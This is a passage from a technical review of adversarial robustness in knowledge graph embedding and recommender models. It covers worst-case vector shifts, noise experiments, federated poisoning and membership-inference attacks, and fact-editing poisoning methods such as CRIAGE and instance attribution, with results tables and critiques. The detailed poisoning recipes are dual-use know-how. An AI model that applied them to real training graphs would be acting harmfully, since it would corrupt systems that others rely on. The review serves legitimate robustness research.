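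In *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, He, He and colleagues (2018) compared random shifts with shifts chosen to raise the training loss. Their recommender system scores an item for a user by the dot product of the two vectors, which is DistMult with a relation vector of ones. On data from Gowalla, a location-sharing service, they shifted every user and item vector by at most 0.4 and measured the change in NDCG, a ranking measure that, like MRR, gives most weight to the top places. Random shifts lowered NDCG by 1.6%, while the shifts chosen to raise the loss lowered it by 21.2%.

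The advantage shrank as the shifts grew. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, report that for shifts of length 1 the same comparison gave 10% against 55%, a ratio between 5 and 6, down from 13. Neither ratio tests the 1/√d rule directly, because NDCG does not fall in proportion to the score gap and He and colleagues moved all the vectors at once.

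Their experiment also suggests that a shift can greatly worsen a ranking with thousands of items even if it rarely moves any given rival above a known item. At length 1, the model's accuracy at putting a known item above one randomly sampled rival fell by only 5.1%, while NDCG over the full ranking fell by 55.4%. Some of the difference may have another cause, since accuracy was measured on pairs from the training data and NDCG on test data.

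### Why the length of a shift can mislead

Doubling the head vector in the DistMult example, from (4, 2.5) to (8, 5), doubles every tail's score, so the ranking of tails stays the same. The score gap grows from 0.2 to 0.4, and the smallest shift in h that closes it grows from 0.4 to 0.8. Measured by the absolute length of that shift, the model becomes twice as robust on this query, even though its answers are the same.

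Across a whole model, doubling every entity vector and dividing every relation vector by four also leaves all DistMult scores unchanged. The smallest shift in h still doubles to 0.8, while the smallest shift in r drops from 0.15 to 0.04. Two models with identical scores could therefore lead a researcher to opposite conclusions about whether entities or relations are more vulnerable.

Trained models differ in the length of their entity vectors. Chandrahas, Sharma and Talukdar (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Geometry of Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, trained six models on FB15k and varied the number of false triples per true one from 1 to 100. In the multiplicative models DistMult and ComplEx, the average entity vector got shorter as the number of false triples increased. It hardly changed in TransE and two other additive models, which keep entity vectors within length 1. Among multiplicative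 models trained with the same number of false triples, longer vectors went with better predictions. A test with a fixed shift length would then tend to favour the more accurate model because its vectors are longer, which is unrelated to robustness. Yang and colleagues avoided part of the problem in the original DistMult by resetting entity vectors to length 1 after each training step, but they only mildly penalised the size of relation vectors.

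Dividing the shift by the length of the vector, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do for images, corrects for overall scale but not for every change that leaves the scores the same. In the DistMult example, the shift in h is 8.5% of the vector's length both before and after doubling. If we instead double only the first coordinate of all entity vectors and divide the first coordinate of all relation vectors by four, the scores are again identical, but the smallest shift is now 5.6% of the length of h.

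Relative length also fails for TransE because it can change when the scores don't. Adding the same vector to every entity changes no score, since h and t move together. Query A's head is at (0, 0), so the relative length of a 0.15 shift is undefined, but it is 1.5% after (10, 0) is added to every entity. Standard TransE prevents this by requiring entity vectors to have unit length. Dividing the smallest shift by the distance between the two candidates gives a measure that doesn't need this rule. In query A it is 0.15 / 0.7, or about 21%. For TransE with straight-line distance, this ratio stays the same when the whole space is moved, rotated or rescaled. Méroué and colleagues name these kinds of difference between embedding spaces from separate training runs.

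The direction of entity vectors matters as well as their length. Chandrahas and colleagues found that entity vectors in multiplicative models point in roughly the same direction, while those in additive models spread out evenly. Most of a DistMult vector's length therefore lies along a direction it shares with the other entities, and a shift of 5% may be large compared with the differences between entities. This makes comparisons of shift length between model families weak evidence. Comparing worst-case with random shifts inside one trained model, as He and colleagues did, avoids most of these problems.

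### Searching where no formula exists

ConvE uses the candidate's embedding only in the last step, a dot product with the convolution's output, so the smallest shift in t that closes the score gap is still exactly the gap divided by the length of that output. No such formula exists for a shift in h or r, because the gap is not linear in either vector.

Researchers use the gradient instead, a list of slopes that shows how fast the gap grows when each number in the vector increases slightly. The software computes it with the same routine it uses for training. A search steps in the opposite direction to the gradient, where the gap falls fastest. *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* applies the same idea to the score of a single triple to choose where to push an entity. In TransE with squared distance and in DistMult, the gradient of the gap with respect to h is the same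 wherever h is, so one step against it is already the worst-case shift.

In ConvE the gradient changes as the vector moves, so a single long step may miss a shift that changes the ranking. A multi-step search takes a short step, recomputes the gradient, and continues, cutting the total shift back whenever it exceeds the budget. *DeepFool* treats the model as linear around the current point, uses the formula to jump to where the rival's score should equal the current answer's, and repeats from there until the answer changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that this does not guarantee the smallest shift. On image classifiers, its shifts were about a fifth as long as those of a common one-step method, and on two large ImageNet networks they were less than a tenth as long. The one-step method would therefore have made those networks seem far more robust than they were.

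Anelli and colleagues compared one-step and multi-step attacks on the dot-product recommender. With a budget of 0.5 on listening data from Last.fm, one step cut NDCG from 0.2033 to 0.1216, and 25 steps cut it to 0.0080, about as bad as recommending at random. They also found that a multi-step attack with a budget of 0.1 did as much damage as a one-step attack with a budget of 0.5.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the one-step formula limits the total length of the shift, whereas the multi-step formula limits each number in it separately. With a budget of 0.1, each of the 25 steps has length 0.025, and together they can reach 0.625, which is longer than the single step of 0.5. Part of the gain is real, since user and item vectors move together and the best direction for one depends on where the other has moved, but the comparison doesn't show how large that part is.

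Graph neural networks make the search even harder. A model such as RGCN computes each entity's vector from those of its neighbours in the graph. If the starting vector of Marie Curie shifts, the computed vectors of Warsaw, Pierre Curie and both her prizes shift too, so the landing point and several candidates move at once. The gradient combines all these effects, but only at the search's current point. Fawzi and colleagues show that the 1/√d rule carries over to non-linear models if the boundary between two answers is nearly flat close to the input, and that it must be flatter in higher dimensions. Their estimates fitted deep image networks well.

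When a search succeeds, the smallest shift is at most as long as the one it found. A failed search is very weak evidence that no such shift exists, since a better method or more steps might have found one. With thousands of entities, testing only the few highest-ranked rivals would save computing time but could miss a case like query A, where the third-ranked entity was the easiest to bring to the top.

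## Experiments that change the vectors directly

The formulas for the smallest shift apply to a trained model. The main experiment on link prediction, in *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks* (Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), instead shifts vectors at random during training. Kapoor and colleagues also added noise to the facts and the labels and compared the damage.

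### Noise in the graph, the labels and the vectors

Kapoor and colleagues trained DistMult, ComplEx and three newer models, QMult, Keci and MuRE. QMult uses quaternions, which have four parts where complex numbers have two. Keci has a more general formula, with DistMult and ComplEx as special cases. MuRE combines relation-specific stretching with a translation like TransE's. Every vector held 32 real numbers, so a ComplEx vector had 16 complex ones. Two of the datasets are tiny, the medical concept graph UMLS (135 entities) and KINSHIP (104 entities). The others are FB15k-237, WN18RR and NELL-995-h100, which has 22,411 entities from automatically extracted facts.

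One training example was a pair such as (Albert Einstein, born in) with a label for every entity in the graph, 1 for Ulm and 0 for the rest. The program picked some share of the examples at random and changed them in one of three ways:

- Graph noise replaced the head or the relation and kept the labels, so (Pierre-Simon Laplace, born in) might get the answer Ulm.
- Label noise flipped every label, so that Einstein was born everywhere except Ulm.
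- Vector noise added random numbers to the vector of Einstein or to that of "born in", and a coin toss decided which.

The share of altered examples ranged from 1% to 64%, doubling at each step. Each setting ran for 100 epochs (passes over the training data) with five seeds. The effect on test MRR depended heavily on the size of the graph.

| Noise added to | UMLS and KINSHIP | WN18RR, NELL-995-h100 and FB15k-237 |
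|---|---|---|
| Graph | Clear drop at 32% and 64% | Drop from 8% for MuRE and Keci on FB15k-237; almost no effect on NELL-995-h100 |
| Labels | Steep drop at higher shares | MRR close to 0 at the smallest share |
| Vectors | Drop from 1% or 2% | Drop from 16% |

According to the paper's abstract, label noise is the most harmful, followed by vector noise and then graph noise. That order holds for the large graphs, but on UMLS and KINSHIP, vector noise did more damage than label noise when the share of noise was low.

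Kapoor and colleagues suggest that vectors trained on larger graphs spread over a broader space, so the same noise matters less. They did not measure the distances between vectors, and the number of training steps could also explain the difference. Each step used 1,024 examples, so an epoch took a few steps on UMLS and probably more than a hundred on FB15k-237. More steps give training more chances to average out random noise.

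The collapse under label noise is easier to explain, because each flipped example adds many false facts. Flipping the labels of one WN18RR example marks 40,942 wrong answers as true. The graph has only 86,835 training triples, so almost a third of the "true" facts are then false. On UMLS the same flip adds only 134 false facts to 5,216 true ones. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that flipping 0.1% of the label lists adds 3.5 million false triples to WN18RR and 3.9 million to FB15k-237. Their totals seem to count one label list per training triple, although an entity-relation pair with several answers has only one list. But even half of 3.9 million would be seven times the number of true triples in FB15k-237. Label noise of 1% is therefore a much larger change than graph noise of 1%, which partly explains the ranking of the three kinds of noise.

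The paper is inconsistent about the smallest share it tested. Its list of settings starts at 1%, but the results section reports that 0.1% of label noise already brought every model's MRR close to 0 on the three large graphs. The label noise charts cover only UMLS and KINSHIP, so they don't show which figure is correct. A collapse is plausible at either value, since 1% would add ten times as many false triples as 0.1%.

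Graph noise had little effect on NELL-995-h100 at any share, and small amounts raised the MRR of every model except MuRE. But in a later test, *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani and colleagues used random edits as a baseline on the same five datasets and found a drop. Corrupting 6% of the training triples in NELL-995-h100 lowered MRR by 2.9% to 9.6% across the five models that Kapoor and colleagues had used. The difference may come from how long the noise lasts. Memariani and colleagues edited the graph once, before training, so a corrupted triple stayed corrupted. Kapoor and colleagues picked new examples in every batch, so at a share of about 6% the model would train on the correct version of a fact in most epochs.

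### Why this does not test a finished model

Kapoor and colleagues shifted vectors before each epoch, so a full pass of training followed even the last shift. The final MRR therefore measures how well training works despite noise, rather than how much the same shifts would harm a finished model, which has no further training to repair the damage.

The paper also doesn't specify whether the program saved each shifted vector or discarded it after one example. If it saved them, noise would have built up quickly in WN18RR's relation vectors, because the dataset has so few relations that a 1% share would shift each vector dozens of times per epoch. Since low shares hardly affected WN18RR, the program probably discarded the shifts. In that case, the procedure resembles the training on random noise that Song and colleagues use as a defence.

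The coin toss is also a problem because the shift needed to change an answer can differ between a head vector and a relation vector. Each run mixed both kinds of noise and produced one MRR, so we can't tell from the results whether the models are more robust to noise in heads or in relations. Separate runs for each kind of noise would have shown this. The experiment also left out shifts to the candidate answers, although moving a candidate has the widest side effects.

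Most importantly, the paper specifies a uniform distribution for the noise but not its range, so the size of the noise is unknown. The 16% threshold on large graphs is a share of examples and can't be converted into a shift length. If all five models received noise from the same range, the disturbance was proportionally larger for models with shorter vectors. Random noise also understates the danger from a deliberately chosen shift. By the 1/√d rule, a random shift in 32 dimensions typically has about 0.18 of the worst-case effect on a given score gap.

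A literature search found no systematic test of worst-case changes to the vectors of trained link prediction models. The certified radii of Song and colleagues come closest, but they don't show how small a change can be and still alter a prediction.

In *Mind The Margins*, Memariani and colleagues compute a related margin on trained models, defined as a training triple's score minus the 99th percentile of the scores of other tails for the same query, excluding tails that are also recorded answers. They use this margin to choose which triples to add or delete before retraining, and don't shift the vectors directly. The margin is looser than the score gap because about 145 competing tails on FB15k-237 score above the 99th percentile, so a triple with a positive margin can still rank below 100th place.

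The missing experiment would take little compute for the simpler models. A researcher could freeze a trained DistMult model, apply the formulas to every test query, and compare the smallest shifts in head, relation and candidate vectors with random shifts of the same length. On FB15k-237, this would mean checking about 40,900 queries against 14,540 rivals each, or roughly 600 million pairs. One graphics card could handle this without any retraining.

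### Training on altered vectors

Altering the training data can also improve a model. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the gains from light graph noise to regularisation, arguing that noise makes it harder for a model to memorise its training triples, so it may do better on new ones. All the gains they describe came from noise in the graph, so these gains are not evidence that noise in the vectors helps.

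Minervini, Demeester and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors*, alter vectors on purpose to teach a model logical rules. An embedding model scores each triple separately, so it can score (cat, is a, feline) and (feline, is a, animal) highly and still give (cat, is a, animal) a low score. Their method, Adversarial Set Regularisation, adds a penalty for such failures:

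inconsistency loss = max(0, score of the premises − score of the conclusion)

If a rule has two premises, the lower of their scores counts. A search routine inside the training program, the adversary, looks for the vectors that make this penalty largest. For the "is a" rule it picks three vectors, one for each place that an entity can fill, and they need not belong to any real entity. The model then trains against them:

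minimize over the model's parameters the largest (fact loss + α · inconsistency loss) over the adversary's vectors

The fact loss is the ordinary loss on true and made-up false triples, and α sets the weight of the rules. Each round of training starts the adversary's vectors at those of random entities, moves them up the gradient of the penalty for one or ten steps, and then trains the model for one or ten steps. The adversary's vectors and the real entity vectors must stay in the same region, either the unit sphere (vectors of length 1) or the unit cube (every number between 0 and 1). Because the adversary supplies the entity vectors, the penalty acts only on the relations.

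For simple rules the search is unnecessary, since algebra gives the worst case. Take the rule that "capital of" implies "located in", and call their DistMult vectors b and r. For entity vectors x and y, the first score exceeds the second by the sum of (bᵢ − rᵢ)xᵢyᵢ. In the cube, the adversary does best by setting xᵢ and yᵢ to 1 wherever bᵢ is larger than rᵢ, and to 0 elsewhere:

largest penalty = sum of max(0, bᵢ − rᵢ)

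With b = (0.5, 0.2) and r = (0.3, 0.6), the penalty is 0.2, all of it from the first coordinate. If training raises r₁ to 0.5, the penalty falls to zero and the rule holds for every pair of vectors in the cube, including the vectors of entities that never appear with either relation in training.

On the sphere, the adversary can also use negative numbers, and the maximum penalty is the largest absolute difference between bᵢ and rᵢ, here 0.4. This penalty is zero only when the two relation vectors are identical, in which case the model can't distinguish a capital from any other city in the country. Tests on small artificial graphs support this. For rules of this form, DistMult's score on a measure that runs up to 100 rose from 59.2 to 86.3 with the cube, and from 61.3 to 79.2 with the sphere.

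The larger test used FB122, a part of Freebase with 9,738 entities, and an existing set of rules. The table gives MRR with and without the regularisation, separately for test triples that the rules imply and for all others.

| | Implied by the rules | Not implied | All test triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.874 → 0.948 | 0.313 → 0.330 | 0.628 → 0.675 |
| ComplEx | 0.887 → 0.984 | 0.329 → 0.338 | 0.641 → 0.698 |

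More than four fifths of the overall gain comes from the implied triples, which a program could deduce by applying the rules directly. On the other triples, MRR rose slightly and Hits@10 fell slightly, from 45.3% to 44.9% for DistMult. The gains were also small on WN18, the older version of WN18RR. ComplEx improved from 0.356 to 0.366 with a fifth of the training data, and from 0.538 to 0.540 with half.

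Minervini and colleagues describe the regularised models as more robust, but they measured accuracy on unaltered data and did not attack the models. Their adversary can choose any point in the cube or sphere, whereas the one in ordinary adversarial training must stay within a short distance of a real vector. The method therefore enforces a rule across the whole space and does nothing specific to widen the score gap around Marie Curie.

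Two standard techniques train models against short shifts. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) searches for a shift in one step and changes every number by the same amount, while projected gradient descent (PGD) searches in several steps. He and colleagues trained their recommender against one-step shifts, and the idea should carry over to DistMult. A brief search found no later work that uses either technique on the entity and relation vectors of link prediction models.

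### Attackers who can send vectors

An outsider normally can't edit a model's vectors, but federated training lets every participant influence them. Suppose several hospitals with private knowledge graphs want to learn from one another without sharing facts. In a common design, each hospital trains on its own graph and sends its entity vectors to a server. The server averages the hospitals' versions of each vector and returns the result for further training. A dishonest hospital can send any vectors it likes.

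Averaging weakens the attack but doesn't prevent it. If three participants count equally, an attacker has to move its own copy of a vector three times as far as it wants the average to move. In the toy TransE example, shifting Marie Curie's vector by 0.071 was enough to make Paris score as high as Warsaw, so the attacker would need to send a vector about 0.21 away from the honest one (ignoring the rule that entity vectors have length 1). If the victim's graph contains (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), the victim's next round of training moves the vector back towards its earlier position, and the attacker has to shift it again.

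*Quantifying and Defending against Privacy Threats on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2023) describes an attack that lets a malicious participant find out whether a victim, such as a hospital, holds a certain triple. The attacker reverses its copy of the tail's vector, which makes the triple look false, and waits several rounds. If the victim's graph contains the triple, training makes it look plausible again, and a large enough recovery reveals that the triple is there. The paper proposes a defence based on differential privacy, in which participants add enough noise to prevent outsiders from detecting any single triple.

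*Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024) presents a method for making a victim predict chosen false facts without seeing its graph. The attacker first infers which relations the victim's graph contains. It then trains a shadow model, a local stand-in for the victim's model, on data that includes the false facts, and sends updates from this model to the server. The attacker adjusts these poisoned updates from round to round so that the victim's vectors shift gradually. On TransE with WN18RR, the attack succeeded in 100% of cases and performance on the original task hardly changed, so a participant who monitors only overall MRR would probably not notice the attack.

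*SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, divides general defences for federated learning into two groups. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a statistic that a few extreme values can't move far, such as the median. Outlier detection looks for abnormal updates and removes them. Outlier detection is harder with knowledge graphs because honest participants hold different facts, so their vectors for the same entity will differ even without an attack.

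Results from recommender systems suggest that a median may not be enough either. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (2025) tests attackers who send false updates for item vectors. Attackers with limited knowledge and capability cut performance by about 56% on average when they made up 5% of participants, and by 78% at 15%. In a test on a graph neural network with 10% malicious participants, performance dropped sharply even when the server took medians, and the attack still worked when participants applied differential privacy to their updates.

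The "sparse aggregation" in the paper's title suggests a weakness that federated knowledge graphs probably share. A median protects a vector only if most of the participants who send a version of it are honest. When an entity appears in just two participants' graphs, the median of their versions is the average.

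## Attacks that edit facts to move an entity's vector

An attacker who can't send vectors to a server can still move them by editing the training facts, since training on a triple changes the vectors of its entities. It is hard to find the few edits, among thousands or millions, that move a vector in a useful direction. Retraining the model to test each edit takes too long, so attackers estimate each edit's effect from the trained model.

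### From a wanted shift to a list of edits

*Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* starts with the vector and works back to the facts. The target is a fact that the graph lacks but the model scores highly, such as (Marie Curie, citizen of, Poland). The attacker computes the gradient of the target's score f with respect to the head vector h and takes a step in the opposite direction:

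wanted shift δ = −ε · (gradient of f(h, r, t) with respect to h)

The step size is ε. In DistMult, the gradient of the score with respect to h is r ⊙ t. In TransE with squared distance, the step moves h + r directly away from t.

The attacker then scores every possible edit by how well it serves this shift. For a fact (h, u, v), with another relation u and another tail v, the scores are

benefit of deleting = f(h, u, v) − λ₁ · f(h + δ, u, v)

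benefit of adding = λ₂ · f(h + δ, u, v) − λ₃ · f(h, u, v)

where the attacker chooses the weights λ. A fact that fits worse after the shift was holding h in place, so deleting it helps. A fact that fits better after the shift pulls h in the wanted direction, so adding it helps. The attacker makes the M edits with the highest benefit, where M is the budget per target.

For DistMult with all weights equal to 1, the benefit of a deletion is ε (r ⊙ t) · (u ⊙ v). The attack deletes the fact whose u ⊙ v has the largest dot product with the target's r ⊙ t, and adds the fact whose u ⊙ v points most nearly the opposite way. Suppose r ⊙ t is (0.5, 0.2) for "citizen of Poland", while u ⊙ v is (0.6, 0.1) for "born in Warsaw" and (−0.2, 0.5) for "won the Franklin Medal". The dot products with the target are 0.32 and 0, so the attacker deletes the birthplace, which common sense also suggests is the better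 evidence of citizenship.

One weakness of this approach is that it aims for a shift that lowers the target's score, whereas the ranking depends on the gap between the target's score and its rival's. In the earlier DistMult example with h = (4, 2.5), a worst-case shift of length 0.4 closed a gap of 0.2. A shift of the same length directly opposite to r ⊙ t closes only about 0.05 of that gap, because it also lowers the rival's score. This weakness may be greater in trained multiplicative models, whose entity vectors point in roughly the same direction.

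### Editing a neighbour's facts instead

Someone who checks Marie Curie's facts could notice a direct attack. An indirect attack edits a neighbour's facts instead. For example, deleting (Warsaw, city in, Poland) shifts Warsaw's vector, which in turn shifts Marie Curie's vector through the triple (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw).

The attacker lists the paths leading out from the target's head and works out a wanted shift for each entity along a path. For a neighbour v, linked to h by relation u, this is the shift δᵥ of fixed length that makes

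f(h + δ, u, v + δᵥ) − f(h, u, v + δᵥ)

as large as possible. After v moves this way, the triple between them favours the shifted position of h over its old one. In DistMult, δᵥ points along u ⊙ δ. The attacker scores edits to the neighbour's facts with the same benefit formulas and then subtracts a penalty:

penalty = λ · log(average number of facts per entity on the path + largest such number)

The penalty is there because an entity with many facts hardly moves when one neighbour does, so it blocks the path.

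### What the edits did to 100 facts

The experiment targeted 100 random test facts from each of FB15k and WN18. The attacked models were TransE, TransR and RESCAL. TransR is a variant of TransE that projects entities into a separate space for each relation. RESCAL, which DistMult simplifies, gives each relation a full matrix. All edits went into the graph together before retraining. The table gives TransE's MRR on the targets, which was 0.26 on FB15k and 0.39 on WN18 before any edits.

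| Attack | FB15k, edits per target | Random edits | Chosen edits | WN18, edits per target | Random edits | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deletion | 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Direct addition | 8 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Indirect deletion | 20 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Indirect addition | 60 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Direct deletion on WN18 did by far the most damage. Deleting 100 triples, 0.07% of the training set, cut TransE's MRR by almost three quarters and RESCAL's from 0.41 to 0.02. Some of this damage may be specific to WN18, one of the older benchmarks with leaked test answers, where a single training fact can be a near copy of the target.

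On FB15k, adding eight chosen facts per target lowered TransE's MRR no more than adding eight random ones, although it lowered Hits@10 slightly more (to 0.42, against 0.46). The paper attributes the difference between the datasets to FB15k having many more facts per entity.

The indirect results are harder to interpret because retraining alone can apparently move MRR on 100 facts by about 0.05. Random indirect deletions on WN18 raised TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.44, and there is no reason for random deletions to help. The chosen indirect deletions lowered it by 0.04. Across both datasets and all three models, ten of the twelve indirect attacks lowered MRR by 0.04 or less, which retraining alone could explain. All twelve lowered it, so there is probably a small real effect, but the attacks on each model are all compared with the same unedited run, so they aren't independent tests.

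The indirect attack is also less stealthy than it sounds. The experiment edited only the facts of direct neighbours, while the argument for stealth relies on more distant edits, which would require a defender to check exponentially more facts. The attack also needed up to 60 added facts per target, or 6,000 in all.

### CRIAGE: estimating where the vector ends up

Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, try to predict the retrained vector itself with a method called CRIAGE. They consider only edits that share the target's tail t, and assume that such an edit changes the vector of t but not those of h and r.

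In the models they attack, DistMult and ConvE, the score is a dot product q · t. For DistMult q is h ⊙ r, and for ConvE it is the output of the convolution. A fake fact (h′, r′, t) has its own vector q′. When training ends, the pulls on t from all its facts cancel out. Adding the fake fact upsets this balance with an extra pull of (1 − φ) q′, where φ is the probability that the model gives the fake fact, and t moves until the pulls cancel again. A Taylor approximation, which treats the pulls as changing linearly near the old position, estimates how far t moves:

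shift in t ≈ (1 − φ) · (H + φ(1 − φ) q′q′ᵀ)⁻¹ q′

change in the target's score ≈ q · (shift in t)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that measures how strongly the existing facts resist changes to t's vector. Suppose each vector is a single number, with q′ = −1, φ = 0.2 and q = 0.5. If t has many facts and H = 4, the shift is −0.8 / 4.16 ≈ −0.19, and the target's score falls by about 0.10. If t has few facts and H = 0.5, the shift is −0.8 / 0.66 ≈ −1.21, and the score falls by about 0.61. For a deletion, the sign of the estimate flips.

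Because of the factor 1 − φ, a fact the model already fits well has almost no effect on an entity's vector at the end of training. The benefit formula in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* is based on the opposite idea, that the most plausible facts contribute most to the vector.

#### Turning a vector back into a fact

For deletions, CRIAGE tries every fact that shares the target's tail. Additions are harder because the added fact can have any head and relation, which gives about 4.6 million pairs per target on YAGO3-10, a graph of 123,170 entities. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore treat q′ as a free vector and use gradient steps to find the value that changes the target's score most. They then need a head and relation that produce this vector.

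The attack uses a trained decoder, a small network that takes a vector q′ and outputs a head and a relation. The training examples come from running real head-relation pairs through the link prediction model's formula, so the correct output is always known. On pairs from the test sets, the decoder recovered both the head and the relation 89.5% of the time for DistMult on WN18 and 98.0% for ConvE on YAGO3-10, with the other two model-dataset combinations in between.

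These accuracies apply to vectors that come from a real pair. The gradient search can stop at a vector that no pair produces. The decoder will still return a pair, but that pair's own q′ may be far from the one the search found. It is unclear how much this reduces the damage the attack does.

#### Checking the estimate against retraining

Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked the Taylor estimate on two small graphs, Nations (14 entities) and Kinship (104 entities), using vectors of 10 numbers. For each of 10 random targets, they deleted the neighbouring facts one at a time, retrained the model after each deletion, and recorded the true change in the target's score. For additions, they did the same with 200 random candidates. They compared the true order of the candidates with the order CRIAGE predicted.

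The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, was 0.94 to 0.95 on Nations and 0.99 on Kinship. Ranking candidates by the model's own score gave correlations near 0, so highly scored facts are not necessarily influential. The influence function, a more complete estimate that uses the Hessian of all the model's parameters, reached 0.99 on both graphs, but it ran out of memory unless the graph and vectors were very small.

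This is good evidence for the formula, but it may not carry over to graphs with tens of thousands of entities. In Nations, each entity appears in more than 200 training triples on average, so one edit shifts a vector only slightly and a linear approximation should work well. On a sparse graph, one edit can shift a vector a long way. The check also involved trying candidates one by one, so it did not use the decoder.

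#### All test facts and the uncertain ones

In the main experiment, Pezeshkpour and colleagues added one fact per target, retrained the model, and measured Hits@1. They used 5,000 test facts from each graph as targets, along with 100 "uncertain" facts, which the model ranked first but by the smallest margins. The table gives the change in Hits@1 in percentage points.

| | YAGO3-10, all | YAGO3-10, uncertain | WN18, all | WN18, uncertain |
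|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult, random additions | −2.1 | −12.4 | −2.0 | −9.6 |
| DistMult, CRIAGE | −10.1 | −50.7 | −15.2 | −27.3 |
| ConvE, random additions | −2.8 | −17.0 | −3.2 | −10.3 |
| ConvE, CRIAGE | −9.3 | −45.2 | −14.2 | −21.6 |

The paper's introduction reports drops of "up to 27.3% and 50.7%", but both figures come from the 100 uncertain facts. On all test facts, the drops are 15.2 and 10.1 points. The uncertain facts are more fragile under any edit. They start at 100% by construction, so retraining can only lower their score, and random additions lower it about six times as much as they lower the score on the full YAGO3-10 test set. On that graph, CRIAGE lowered DistMult's score four to five times as much as random additions did, whether or not the targets were uncertain.

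The CRIAGE rows combine two attacks. One lowers the score of the true fact, and the other raises the score of the false fact ranked just below it. For each target, the program picks the attack with the larger estimated effect. Used alone, raising the false fact's score lowered Hits@1 more in every case. Pezeshkpour and colleagues explain that other facts support a true fact, while an attacker raising a false one has no evidence in the graph to overcome.

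The added facts are often absurd. To lower DistMult's score for (Princess Henriette, has child, Violante Bavaria), CRIAGE added (Al Jazira Club, plays for, Violante Bavaria). To attack the fact that India contains the Jalna District, it added (United States, has won prize, India). Most of the examples make the target's tail look like a different type of thing, so a human editor or type check would catch them. The experiment therefore measures how sensitive the models are to added facts, and an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would probably do less damage.

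#### Explanations and error detection

The deletion version of CRIAGE can also explain a prediction by identifying the existing fact whose removal would lower the prediction's score most. Pezeshkpour and colleagues collected such facts on YAGO3-10 and kept the patterns that recurred in more than 90% of cases. Both models inferred that someone has a child if their spouse does. ConvE also inferred that a place in one area is in a neighbouring area, which is a bad rule because, for example, a city in Poland is not in Germany.

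The same estimate can help find errors. A false fact should agree poorly with the facts around it, so deleting it should barely change the score of a true fact nearby. To test this, Pezeshkpour and colleagues picked 100 random facts, planted one false fact beside each, retrained DistMult, and flagged the neighbour with the least influence on the original fact. This method found the planted fact 42% of the time when its head and relation were both random, and 55% of the time when it had a random head but kept the original relation. Flagging the lowest-scoring neighbour found it 16% and 26% of the time, respectively, and guessing found it 19.7% of the time. The test assumes that each neighbourhood contains exactly one error, which a real cleaning tool could not know.

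### Instance attribution

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, borrow their attacks from research on explaining models. Instance attribution identifies the training examples that contributed most to a given prediction, and an attacker can then delete the top one. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider only training facts that share the target's head or tail, and they score each one in three ways.

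Similarity-based attacks treat the training fact whose feature vector is most similar to the target's as the most influential. A triple's feature vector is the score function before its final sum. In DistMult this is h ⊙ r ⊙ t, and in TransE it is −(h + r − t). Bhardwaj and colleagues measured similarity with the dot product, straight-line distance, and cosine similarity, which compares only direction.

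**Gradient similarity.** The attacker computes how training on the target fact and training on another fact would each change the model's parameters. If the two changes point in similar directions, learning one fact also helps the model score the other.

**Influence functions.** These also use gradients, but correct for the way the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place:

influence of x on z = g(z) · H⁻¹ g(x)

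Here g(x) and g(z) are the gradients for the training fact and the target, and H is now the Hessian of the whole model. DistMult on WN18RR, with 200 numbers per entity, has about 8 million parameters, so H would have about 66 trillion entries. The attack therefore estimates the product from samples of the training data, which takes a full pass over the data for every target.

To add a fact, the attacker copies the most influential existing fact and replaces the entity that isn't in the target with the least similar entity in the graph. If the target involves Marie Curie and the most influential fact is (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), the attacker gives her a second birthplace, the entity least similar to Warsaw.

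#### Results of one deletion per target

Bhardwaj and colleagues attacked 100 test facts per model. The unedited model ranked all of them first, so MRR starts at 1.00. They deleted one fact per target and retrained the model. The table gives the resulting MRR on the targets. "Random" means deleting a random fact that shares an entity with the target, and "direct" is the direct deletion attack from 2019.

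| | Random | Direct | Cosine | Gradient cosine | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WN18RR** | | | | | |
| DistMult | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| ComplEx | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| ConvE | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| TransE | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| **FB15k-237** | | | | | |
| DistMult | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
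| ConvE | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| TransE | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

CRIAGE worked only for DistMult, where it reached 0.73 on WN18RR and 0.62 on FB15k-237. It failed on ConvE because the program could not invert the Hessian.

Choosing 100 deletions for DistMult on WN18RR took 79 minutes with the influence function and 0.07 seconds with cosine similarity. The deletions chosen by cosine similarity damaged link prediction slightly more.

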